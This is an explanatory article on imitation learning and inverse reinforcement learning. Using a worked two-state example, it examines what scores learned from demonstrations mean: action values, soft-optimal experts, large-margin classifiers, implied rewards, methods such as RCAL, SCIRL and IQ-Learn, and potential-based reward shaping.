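# Imitation learning without a defined reward: what scores learned from demonstrations mean

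## Background: demonstrations, rewards and values in a small worked problem

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert performing it. It is also called learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. The expert is usually a person but can be an older control program. An early example was ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in 1988 to steer a van from examples of a human driver's steering.

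After training, many such systems contain a function that assigns numbers to actions. Given a picture of the road, the function might assign 3.1 to steering left and 0.4 to going straight, and the van then goes left. People often call these numbers values or rewards. Both words have exact meanings in reinforcement learning, the neighbouring field in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but in imitation learning nobody has specified a reward. Whether the words still fit depends on how training produced the number and on what we are willing to assume about the expert. A neutral term is "learned score", meaning any number that a model trained on demonstrations assigns to an action, a state or a sequence.

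### Why a task may have demonstrations and no reward

A reward function is a rule that gives a number for each step of a task, and for many tasks it is hard to write one. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer might give +1 for any action near the junction that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This rule leaves out the distance to the car in front and the gap left for the car behind. Each of these needs its own term, which the designer has to balance against the others by trial and error. Recordings of real drivers making the same merge, however, already exist.

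Rewards can be hard to write even for simpler tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole takes a non-trivial reward function if the robot has only camera images. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, stress that a system optimising a written reward may also exploit it in ways the designer never wanted. Trial-and-error learning can also be expensive or dangerous on a physical robot. Showing the robot what to do is often easier than writing a suitable reward or having the robot learn by trial and error.

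Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may work better than learning from demonstrations when a good simulator makes trial and error easy. An inconsistent or mediocre expert is also a poor example to copy.

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, which contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The system chooses an action. A rule called the dynamics, which may involve chance, then determines the next state, and the reward function gives a number for the step. A policy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

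The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

A problem with two states and four choices is enough to make every later distinction concrete:

- In state A, "take" pays 1 and ends the run. "Wait" pays 0 and leads to state B.
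- In state B, "collect" pays 2 and ends the run. "Leave" pays 0 and ends the run.
- The discount is 0.9, and nothing is left to chance.

Only three runs are possible. Taking at once gives a return of 1. Waiting and then collecting gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Waiting and then leaving gives 0.

The discount is part of the task here, just as the rewards are. Waiting and collecting has a return of 2γ, so it beats taking only if γ is above 0.5. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point with a line of five squares, where the run stops at either end but only one end gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 0, only the last step to the goal has any value. With a discount of 1, moving the wrong way from the middle square is worth as much as moving the right way, because the agent can still turn round and reach the goal. With a discount of 0.9, the shorter route is worth more.

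### Values, advantages and greedy choice

A reward applies to a single step, while a value also includes the rewards expected at later steps. The state value V of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The action value Q of an action is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards.

An action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards. If someone tosses a fair coin in state B to decide between collecting and leaving, B is worth 1 on average and waiting in A is worth 0.9, so taking the 1 straight away is the better move. Only the later behaviour has changed, not the rewards or dynamics. Anyone who calls a number an action value should therefore say which reward and which policy it is for.

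For an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats from any state, the usual symbols are V* and Q*. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max Q*(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing one can do next. The matching statement for states, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains it, is that a state's optimal value equals the expected return from the best action in it. The end of a run is worth 0, since no reward follows.

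In the worked problem, we can solve the equation backwards from B. Both actions in B end the run, so Q*(B, collect) = 2 and Q*(B, leave) = 0, which makes V*(B) = 2. In A, taking also ends the run, so Q*(A, take) = 1. Waiting gives no immediate reward and leads to B, so Q*(A, wait) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and V*(A) = 1.8. The optimal expert therefore waits in A and collects in B.

Larger problems often need repeated approximation instead. Value iteration starts from a guess, say 0 for both states, and repeatedly applies the equation to all states. The first pass gives V(B) = 2 but V(A) = 1, because waiting still leads to a state with a guessed value of 0. The second pass corrects V(A) to 1.8, after which the values stop changing. With a discount below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and Murphy notes that the optimal values are the only solution of the equation. Once the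 reward and the dynamics are fixed, we can therefore test whether a table of numbers is Q* by checking whether it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation.

Greedy choice means taking the highest-scoring action in the current state, without looking further ahead. If the scores are Q*, greedy choice is optimal, because Q* already accounts for later rewards. Greedy choice on the immediate rewards would take the reward of 1 in state A and lose 0.8 relative to the optimal action.

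That loss of 0.8 is an example of the last quantity in this family. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the state value:

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better or worse the action is than following the policy in that state. For the optimal policy, the advantages are −0.8 for taking, 0 for waiting, 0 for collecting and −2 for leaving. None can be above 0, because the optimal policy already chooses the best action in each state.

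To get the advantage from Q*, we subtract the same number from every action in a state, 1.8 in A and 2 in B. A constant added to all the scores in one state is called a state offset, and it doesn't change the greedy choice there. But the subtraction does lose information. Waiting and collecting both have an advantage of 0, so the advantages no longer show that B is a better state to be in than A.

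### Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Without the payments, a learner sees only that the expert waited in A and collected in B. The learner can use this record in two classic ways, each to answer a different question.

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2016) compares this to ordinary classification, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. In its plain form the method uses neither a reward nor the dynamics, and the learner need not act in the environment during training. One weakness is that the learner can reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. Pomerleau noticed that a human driver never strays far from the road, so the recordings contained no examples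 of how a van that had drifted off could get back.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or near-optimal. Arora and Doshi define the problem as taking a Markov decision process without its reward function, plus the demonstrated runs, and finding the reward function that best explains those runs. Someone must then use planning or reinforcement learning to find a policy for that reward before the system can act.

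The extra work can be worthwhile when the environment changes. Suppose "wait" now ends the run with no reward instead of leading to B. The cloned policy still waits, and earns 0. A learner that had recovered the true rewards could solve the new problem and earn 1. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, give this as a main attraction of IRL, because a small change in the dynamics can make a policy useless while leaving the reward as useful as before.

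But the learner must have recovered the true rewards, and the demonstrations do not determine them. A reward of 1 for collecting and 0 for everything else also makes "wait, then collect" optimal. With that reward, the learner would be indifferent between taking and waiting in the changed problem. Even a reward of 0 everywhere fits the demonstrations, since it makes every policy optimal. Gleave and Toyer distinguish harmless changes to a reward from other changes. Harmless changes, such as a change of scale or potential-based shaping (a correction computed from the states before and after a step), never alter which policies are optimal. Other changes do, possibly only in states that the expert never visited.

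### The soft-optimal expert

The optimal expert in the worked problem never takes and never leaves, but real demonstrators make mistakes. If the model of the expert allows only perfect behaviour, a single recorded "leave" implies that leaving is at least as good as collecting, even though that choice may have been a slip.

A popular remedy comes from Brian Ziebart's work on maximum causal entropy IRL. It models the expert as someone who maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the expert's choice in each state:

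H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 for a certain choice and 0.693 for a fair coin. A number α, the temperature, sets how much the bonus counts. Under this model, Gleave and Toyer explain, a suboptimal action is a random mistake, and every action keeps some probability. They consider that important for modelling people, who often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks.

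The definitions of value change accordingly. The soft action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses of all later steps. The soft state value also includes the bonus for the choice in the current state. They fit together much as before:

soft Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of soft V(s′)

To see how such an expert behaves, fix one state. The expert picks probabilities that add up to 1 and make Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π) as large as possible. At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one action to another can bring no gain. That condition forces the quantity Q(a) − α log π(a) to be the same for every action. Averaging it over the actions gives back exactly the total that the expert is maximising, so the common number is the soft state value V. Rearranged:

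log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α

So the log-probability of an action equals its soft action value minus the soft state value, divided by the temperature. And since the probabilities add up to 1, the state value must be

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) gives both formulas with an explicit temperature and credits them to Ziebart. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) uses them at temperature 1, where the log-probability equals the soft advantage. An expert that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α) is called a soft-optimal expert.

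At temperature 1, the soft action values in B equal the rewards, 2 and 0, because both actions end the run. The soft state value is V(B) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127. In A, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2.127 = 1.914 and taking is worth 1, so V(A) = log(e¹ + e^1.914) = 2.251. The expert waits in A with probability exp(1.914 − 2.251) = 0.714 and, once in B, collects with probability exp(2 − 2.127) = 0.881.

| State and action | Reward | Q* | Advantage | Soft action value | Log-probability | Probability |
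|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, take | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −1.251 | 0.286 |
| A, wait | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.914 | −0.337 | 0.714 |
| B, collect | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 |
| B, leave | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2.127 | 0.119 |

State B has a soft value of 2.127, although the most anyone can earn there is 2. The soft value is the sum of the expert's average earnings, 1.762, and an entropy bonus of 0.365. The expert averages less than 2 because it occasionally chooses "leave".

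The bonus also affects earlier choices. If every reward in the problem is 0, the soft-optimal expert still waits in A with probability 0.651 rather than 0.5, because waiting leads to a second choice, which brings another bonus. A difference between two log-probabilities can therefore reflect the number of later options as well as the rewards. In the original problem, the log-probabilities of waiting and taking differ by 0.914, while their ordinary action values differ by 0.8. The extra 0.114 arises because the soft value of B is higher than its ordinary value.

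The temperature determines how much the two kinds of expert differ. At a temperature of 0.1, the expert waits more than 99.9% of the time. As the temperature falls towards 0, the soft values approach V* and Q*.

If this expert produces 1,000 demonstrations from state A, on average 286 will be "take", 629 "wait, collect" and 85 "wait, leave". Behaviour cloning on a large enough sample would learn probabilities close to 0.714 for waiting and 0.881 for collecting. The logarithms of those probabilities would be the soft advantages in the table, even though the learner never saw a payment. Subtracting one action's log-probability from another's in the same state cancels V and leaves the difference in their soft action values, divided by the temperature.

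Reading the model's log-probabilities as values requires assuming that the expert chose by soft-optimal reasoning about some reward. A person who waits 714 times in 1,000 out of habit, or because the "take" button sticks, leaves the same record in state A as an expert who reasons that way. The log-probabilities of a model trained on that record would describe either person's behavior equally accurately.

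### Four kinds of learned score

Besides log-probabilities, imitation learning can produce raw scores, which come from classifiers that don't output probabilities. Piot and colleagues describe a large-margin version, in which the training loss penalises the model unless the expert's action outscores each alternative by a set amount. They write the score as Q because they see a close link between such scores and action values.

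Other methods let the learner act in the environment during training. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) divides the methods that use both the expert's states and actions into behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation. The best-known adversarial method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes GAIL as distribution matching, which aims to give the learner's behaviour as a whole the same statistics as the expert's. GAIL's score comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Energy-based models learn a function that is low where the demonstrations are dense, so the preferred action is the one with the lowest value.

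| Learned score | How training produces it |
|---|---|
| Classifier score | Training raises the score of the expert's action above the scores of the other actions in the same state, often by a fixed margin. |
| Energy | Training lowers the energy of state–action pairs found in the demonstrations, relative to other pairs. |
| Discriminator output | A classifier learns to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner changes its policy to make that harder. |
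| Log-probability | Training raises the probability that the model gives to the expert's action in each demonstrated state. |

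## Scores that rank the expert's action first, and the claim that they are action values

Large-margin classifiers learn their scores by a criterion that Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa applied to robot locomotion and manipulation in 2007. As Piot and colleagues write it in their 2016 paper, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the demonstrations:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

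The margin is 0 for the expert's action and, in their experiments, 1 for every other action. Since the maximum also covers the expert's action, the quantity can't fall below 0. It reaches 0 when the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than every other action. Without a margin, identical scores for all actions would also give 0, so minimizing the quantity wouldn't require the expert's action to score higher than the others.

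In the worked problem, suppose a classifier gives waiting a score of 1, taking 0, collecting 1 and leaving 0. These scores reduce the criterion to 0, and always choosing the highest-scoring action reproduces the optimal expert's behavior. But the optimal action values are 1.8, 1, 2 and 0, in the same order.

### What the criterion leaves open

The true gap between the two actions is 0.8 in A and 2 in B. The classifier's gap is 1 in both because the designer chose a margin of 1. A gap of 100 would satisfy the criterion equally well.

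Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the scores small, usually stops the gaps from growing, or even from reaching the margin. *Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) adds λ times the sum of the squared scores, where λ is a number set in advance. Suppose a state with two actions makes up a fraction f of the demonstrations. The penalty centres the two scores on 0, so the penalty for a gap of g is λg²/2. Widening the gap lowers the margin loss at a rate of f until the gap reaches 1. The gap that minimises the loss plus the penalty is therefore f/λ or 1, whichever is smaller. With λ = 0.1, a state that makes up 20% of the demonstrations gets a gap of 1, and a state that makes up 5% gets a gap of 0.5. The second gap is smaller only because the expert visited that state less often, but someone who read the scores as values would conclude that the choice matters less there.

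The criterion also discards most of the information in an inconsistent expert's choices. The soft-optimal expert waits in A 714 times in 1,000. For a gap g between −1 and 1, the average loss without a penalty is 0.714 × (1 − g) + 0.286 × (1 + g), which falls as g increases to 1. Beyond 1 the loss rises, so the best gap is 1. The best gap is also 1 for an expert who waits 990 times in 1,000. A model trained to predict probabilities would distinguish the two experts, because its log-probabilities for waiting and taking would differ by 0.914 for the first and 4.6 for the second.

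Scores from different states have no common zero either. Adding the same offset to every score in a state leaves the criterion unchanged, because the maximum and the expert's score shift by the same amount. If we add 10 to both scores in A, the best actions score 11 in A and 1 in B, even though B is the better state. The penalty on squared scores would remove this offset, but it would do so by centring each state's scores on 0, which erases any difference in worth between states. Offsets don't affect greedy choice, but they can greatly change the total when someone adds scores along a run as if they were rewards.

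### The same distinction in game-playing programs

Programmers of board games met this problem early. Game programs often choose moves with an evaluation function, which scores each position the program could move to. In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro trained backgammon networks with a method he called comparison training. The network received two positions the player could move to and learned which one an expert preferred.

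A network trained this way can choose good moves without estimating who is winning. But backgammon players must also decide whether to accept a doubled stake. As a rule of thumb, a player should accept if their chance of winning is at least 25%. A ranking of the available moves doesn't help with that decision because it doesn't give the chance of winning.

Paul Utgoff and Jeffery Clouse (1991), in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, distinguished two sources of information for training an evaluation function. An expert's choice shows which of several alternatives should score higher, and the later course of a game shows what number the function should have predicted. They trained one function on both. A learner that has only demonstrations, without rewards or results, has only the expert's choices.

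### Every score is the optimal action value of some reward

A short mathematical result nevertheless seems to justify calling any such score an action value. For every function Q over states and actions, Piot and colleagues point out, there is a reward for which Q is the optimal action value. To find it, solve the Bellman optimality equation for the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of max Q(s′, a′)

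With this reward, Q satisfies the equation by construction. The equation has only one solution, so Q is the optimal action value for R, the implied reward.

When the dynamics are fixed, rewards and optimal action-value functions (Q) match one to one. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this match to translate solutions between imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

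For the classifier's scores, waiting has an implied reward of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. The other three actions end the run, so their implied rewards equal their scores. The implied rewards are 0.1 for waiting, 0 for taking, 1 for collecting and 0 for leaving, while the true rewards, in the same order, are 0, 1, 2 and 0. Both sets of rewards make the expert's behaviour optimal, but the implied rewards omit the reward of 1 for taking, which the expert gave up by waiting.

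The result also applies to numbers that were not learned. If four rolls of a die give 2 for waiting, 5 for taking, 1 for collecting and 6 for leaving, these numbers are the optimal action values for rewards of −3.4, 5, 1 and 6, respectively.

The table below lists scores and implied rewards in the order wait, take, collect, leave. Its last column applies each implied reward to the changed problem from the previous section, where taking is the right choice.

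| Source of the scores | Scores | Implied reward | Best action in A if waiting ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal action values | 1.8, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | Take |
| Classifier | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 1, 0 | Wait |
| Classifier, with 1 added to both scores in B | 1, 0, 2, 1 | −0.8, 0, 2, 1 | Take |
| Die | 2, 5, 1, 6 | −3.4, 5, 1, 6 | Take |

The two classifiers fit the demonstrations equally well and choose the same actions in the original problem. They differ only by a state offset in B, which the criterion does not constrain. But the rewards they imply lead to opposite choices when the environment changes. The classifier that chooses correctly in the new problem does so by luck, as does the die.

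A similar result holds for the soft-optimal expert. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, define what they call the inverse soft Bellman operator:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of V(s′)

Here V is the soft state value. They prove that for any fixed policy this operator also matches scores and rewards one to one. If the policy is soft-optimal for Q at temperature 1, the classifier's scores give V(B) = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313, and the implied reward for waiting is 1 − 0.9 × 1.313 = −0.18. If the expert is strictly optimal instead, the same four scores imply a small positive reward for waiting.

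### Assumptions that can make the reading informative

If even random scores are optimal action values for some reward, then we learn nothing about the expert by calling a classifier's scores optimal action values. The claim becomes informative when it is combined with an assumption about the reward that could be false. Researchers have variously assumed that few actions are rewarded, that the reward depends on a fixed set of features, and that its values are small or smooth.

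**Sparse rewards.** Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is 0 almost everywhere. Their method, RCAL, adds a penalty to the large-margin criterion. For every recorded step from s to s′, the penalty is proportional to the absolute size of

Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the implied reward when the next state is certain, and an estimate of it otherwise. The recorded steps need not come from the expert. Random behaviour will do, because the penalty requires only the state, the action and what happened next.

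This penalty lets the learner extend its scores to states that the expert never visited. Suppose the demonstrations cover only B, where collecting has a score of 1, but a random run shows that the action "go" leads from another state, C, to B. To keep the implied reward near 0, the learner must score "go" near 0.9. This score favors heading from C to B, although no demonstration started at C. A plain classifier has no basis for preferring "go" at C, because it doesn't use information about where actions lead.

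But a sparse reward is not necessarily the true one. In the worked problem, suppose the learner sees each of the four actions once and the penalty is weighted by 0.1, as in Piot and colleagues. The classifier's scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 then have a total loss of 0.0275. The true action values have a loss of 0.175, and multiplying them by the best constant reduces it only to 0.094. The wrong scores therefore do better on this criterion. Half of the actions in this small problem have a nonzero reward, so the assumption of sparsity fits poorly.

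Piot and colleagues tested RCAL on a simulated three-lane motorway, where the expert maximised a reward that favoured speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. They measured how much of the expert's value under that reward each learner lost. With five expert recordings and no other data, RCAL did better than the same classifier without RCAL's penalty term. Its advantage became large when they added 100 short runs of random driving.

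A second experiment repeated the comparison on 100 randomly generated decision problems in which a tenth of the states gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave 0. RCAL did slightly better than the plain classifier with expert data alone, and its lead again grew when random runs were added. Both experiments used sparse rewards by design, so they tested RCAL where its assumption of sparsity held. They also measured the quality of the resulting behaviour, which can be good even if the implied reward is wrong.

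In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as a car's speed and the position of the nearest traffic. The expert's action value is then a weighted sum of feature expectations, with the same weights. Each feature expectation is the expected discounted total of that feature after taking an action and then following the expert.

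SCIRL estimates these feature expectations and uses them as inputs to a classifier. The classifier learns weights to rank the expert's actions first, and the same weights define a reward. Unlike most earlier IRL methods, SCIRL doesn't need to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward.

In the worked problem, let one feature mark taking and another mark collecting, with weights u and w. The scores for waiting, taking, collecting and leaving are then 0.9w, u, w and 0. The same two weights determine the scores in both states, so no free offset is left. The true weights, u = 1 and w = 2, give the true action values. But any weights with w above 0 and 0.9w above u rank the demonstrated actions first. The smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 in both states are −0.1 for taking and 1 for collecting. A learner using these weights for its reward would still wait in the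 changed problem, because its reward for taking would be −0.1.

Klein and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expert can fall short of optimal behaviour under the learned reward. The bound shrinks as the classifier's error rate and the error in the feature expectations fall. If both errors are 0, the expert's policy is the only optimal one for that reward.

They anticipate the objection that the bound also holds for a reward of 0 everywhere. They answer that training is very unlikely to produce zero weights, because the classifier would then choose at random and have the worst possible error rate. This answers the objection about the zero reward, but the weights of −0.1 and 1 show that a reward can pass the same test and still be wrong about an action the expert never took.

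If all the data come from the expert, they don't show what would have followed the actions the expert didn't take. Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that any such action merely delays the expert by one step, so its feature expectations are γ times those of the expert's action in the same state. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, steering the car off the road and changing its speed slightly both get 90% of the score of the expert's action. The ranking can still yield useful reward weights, but the scores for the rejected actions come from the assumption and aren't evidence about those actions.

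The shortcut worked well on the motorway simulator. SCIRL performed better with about ten expert steps than an ordinary classifier did with 400. With about 100 steps, SCIRL came close to the expert and matched an older IRL method that had the full dynamics, while running roughly 100 times faster.

A related method called CSI outputs the implied reward. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes its two steps. The first can use any score-based classifier. The second applies the reversed Bellman equation to the classifier's scores to get rewards, then uses regression, the fitting of a function to numerical examples, to extend those rewards to other states and actions. In *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) report that CSI compared well with existing methods on a motorway simulator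 and on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill.

CSI can use an ordinary classifier, so any offsets in the classifier's scores carry over into the regression targets. The choice of regression model then determines which irregularities remain. More recently, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* has applied the same split between classification and regression to the soft-optimal expert, using a classifier that estimates the expert's action probabilities.

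In the usual formulation of maximum-entropy IRL, the goal is to find the reward that gives the expert the largest lead over the best competing policy, where the competitor also receives an entropy bonus. Solving this directly requires finding a new policy for every candidate reward. Garg and colleagues instead search over Q alone, because Q determines both the soft-optimal policy and the implied reward.

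These methods take the amount by which the expert's implied reward exceeds the learner's and subtract a penalty on the reward function. The penalty can limit the reward's range, require the reward to vary smoothly, or grow with the reward's square. Each penalty corresponds to a different measure of distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and the choice can change the solution.

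With the squared penalty and only expert recordings, IQ-Learn's loss has two parts. One is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions, which is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. The other is the squared implied reward along the recorded steps. RCAL also combines a classification loss with a penalty on the implied reward, but it uses margins and absolute values instead of probabilities and squares. Garg and colleagues describe RCAL's kind of regularised cloning as a special case of their framework.

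Their equations also reveal what the recovered reward measures. In the idealised version with the squared penalty, the reward for a state–action pair at the solution is

R(s, a) = 2c × (1 − the learner's visits to the pair ÷ the expert's visits to it)

where visits are discounted frequencies and c is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. A pair that the learner visits half as often as the expert has a reward of c. A pair that both visit equally often has a reward of 0, whatever it truly pays. The entropy bonus generally keeps the learner from matching the expert exactly, so the rewards don't all vanish. Still, they depend on the remaining mismatch between learner and expert, and nothing in the formula guarantees that this resembles the payments the expert was after.

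### How closely IQ-Learn's rewards matched the true ones

Garg and colleagues checked the resemblance in simulated tasks with known rewards. They trained IQ-Learn on demonstrations that did not include the rewards, recovered a reward from the learned Q, and computed its Pearson correlation with the known reward. A correlation of 1 means that one reward is an exact increasing linear function of the other.

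The correlation was 0.99 for CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 0.92 for LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), 0.99 for Hopper (a one-legged robot), 0.86 for Half-Cheetah (a running robot) and 0.67 for the video game Pong. On a small grid, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy IRL and was more than three times as fast.

Garg and colleagues examined Hopper most closely, using ten demonstrations and comparing total rewards per episode (one complete run). Totals are easier to match than rewards at single steps, because a recovered reward function can give reward at the wrong steps and still rank whole episodes correctly.

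Run length can also produce a high correlation by itself. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, so its true total is the number of steps, and the total from any constant positive reward would correlate perfectly with it. Hopper's runs also end early when the robot falls. Half-Cheetah's runs don't end early, which may partly explain its lower correlation.

Other imitation methods also did fairly well on Hopper. The correlation was 0.90 for GAIL, the adversarial method, and 0.72 for SQIL, compared with 0.99 for IQ-Learn. SQIL got its correlation from a reward that only records who took each step, 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner.

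A learner can evidently choose nearly the right actions even when the reward implied by its Q is inaccurate. In Pong, the learner scored 19 on average against the expert's 21, with a reward correlation of only 0.67. In Half-Cheetah, it matched the expert with ten demonstrations, scoring 5,154 against 5,098, with a correlation of 0.86.

All these correlations come from the environment in which the learner trained. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in other environments. They depend on the dynamics because the formula for the implied reward subtracts the value of the state that the action led to during training. In the worked problem, the classifier's implied reward for waiting is 0.1 only because waiting leads to B.

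### When estimating a reward was worth the trouble

A learner that only needs to copy the expert in an unchanged environment could ignore rewards altogether. Piot and colleagues asked in 2013 when estimating one improves the result. They began with theory. For a classifier with error rate ε, trained on states drawn from the expert's own long-run behaviour, they proved that the expected loss relative to the expert is at most

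2ε × the largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)²

The bound holds for any reward, including the unknown one the expert had in mind. Judging by the known bounds, estimating a reward only adds error, since the bound for SCIRL has a similar classification term plus a term for errors in the feature expectations and a constant that can be large.

These bounds are very loose, however. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, the classifier's bound is 20,000 times the error rate times the largest reward. No two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if the classifier errs less than 1% of the time.

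The experimental results were more varied. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and drew 100 sets of demonstrations from each at every sample size. They compared a large-margin classifier with SCIRL and a second IRL method, which is based on relative entropy. They used full knowledge of the dynamics to compute the best policy for each IRL method's learned reward, so that planning errors wouldn't affect the comparison.

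The outcome depended on the kind of reward the expert was maximising:

| Expert's reward | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| A random number for every state–action pair | The classifier did better as the data grew. | The classifier remained the better choice. |
| Non-zero for at most 2% of state–action pairs | The IRL methods did better than before, and the classifier struggled with little data. | With enough data, the IRL methods beat any copy of the expert's old policy. |
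| A random number for every state, whatever the action | The IRL methods did clearly better. | The IRL methods beat any copy of the old policy, and needed less data to do so. |

Piot and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how far ahead the expert had to plan. If every action brings a different reward, the immediate reward largely determines the right choice, and one mistake does little harm because the next state offers similar opportunities. If rewards are rare or depend only on where the learner ends up, one wrong action can lead it away from them for a long time. They present this as an interpretation and say they have no proof. They later built sparsity into RCAL because plain classification had done poorly with sparse rewards.

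To test changed dynamics, Piot and colleagues altered the transition probabilities 50 times in each problem and kept the expert's reward. They used a perfect copy of the expert's old policy as the upper limit for pure imitation. The IRL methods could exceed this limit, which is the best evidence here that a learned reward can contain something a copied policy lacks. This evidence covers only rewards learned with SCIRL's shared weights or with the relative-entropy method, because Piot and colleagues did not test the plain classifier's implied reward. The changes were also fairly mild. Every action could still lead to the same next states as before, with different probabilities, whereas in the changed worked problem waiting no longer leads to B.

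## Using a score as a reward: shaping, advantages and what demonstrations leave open

State offsets don't affect greedy choices, but they can change behaviour when an agent is trained to collect the scores as rewards. In the worked problem, the large-margin classifier gave waiting a score of 1, taking 0, collecting 1 and leaving 0. If these scores are used as rewards, waiting and then collecting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while taking is worth 0, so the agent waits. Subtracting 3 from both scores in B doesn't change the greedy choices or how well the classifier fits the demonstrations, because collecting still outscores leaving by 1. But waiting and then collecting is now worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the agent takes.

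Subtracting 3 from all four scores has the same effect. Waiting and then collecting is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8, less than the −3 for taking, because the longer run incurs the penalty twice. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward would not change how runs compare, since every run would gain or lose the same total. Where runs can end, the constant favours longer runs if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

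### Shaping: additions to a reward that cancel out

Designers of reinforcement learning systems met a similar problem when they added bonuses for progress to speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), uses the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and receives 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the bicycle then gets more reward by repeating those two steps forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 with a learning agent that they rewarded for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise for cycling away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

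The remedy is to take back on the return journey whatever the outward journey earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and set it to 0 at the end of a run. Then add this to the reward for each step from s to s′:

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. The proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation for the original reward. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

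Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = the expected value of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of the action value. The equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal action value for the shaped reward. Within a state, Q* − Φ differs from Q* by the same amount for every action, so shaping doesn't change which action is best.

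The result can also be seen by adding up the shaping rewards over a run. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. With the discount included, everything cancels except −Φ(start), which no later choice can affect. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

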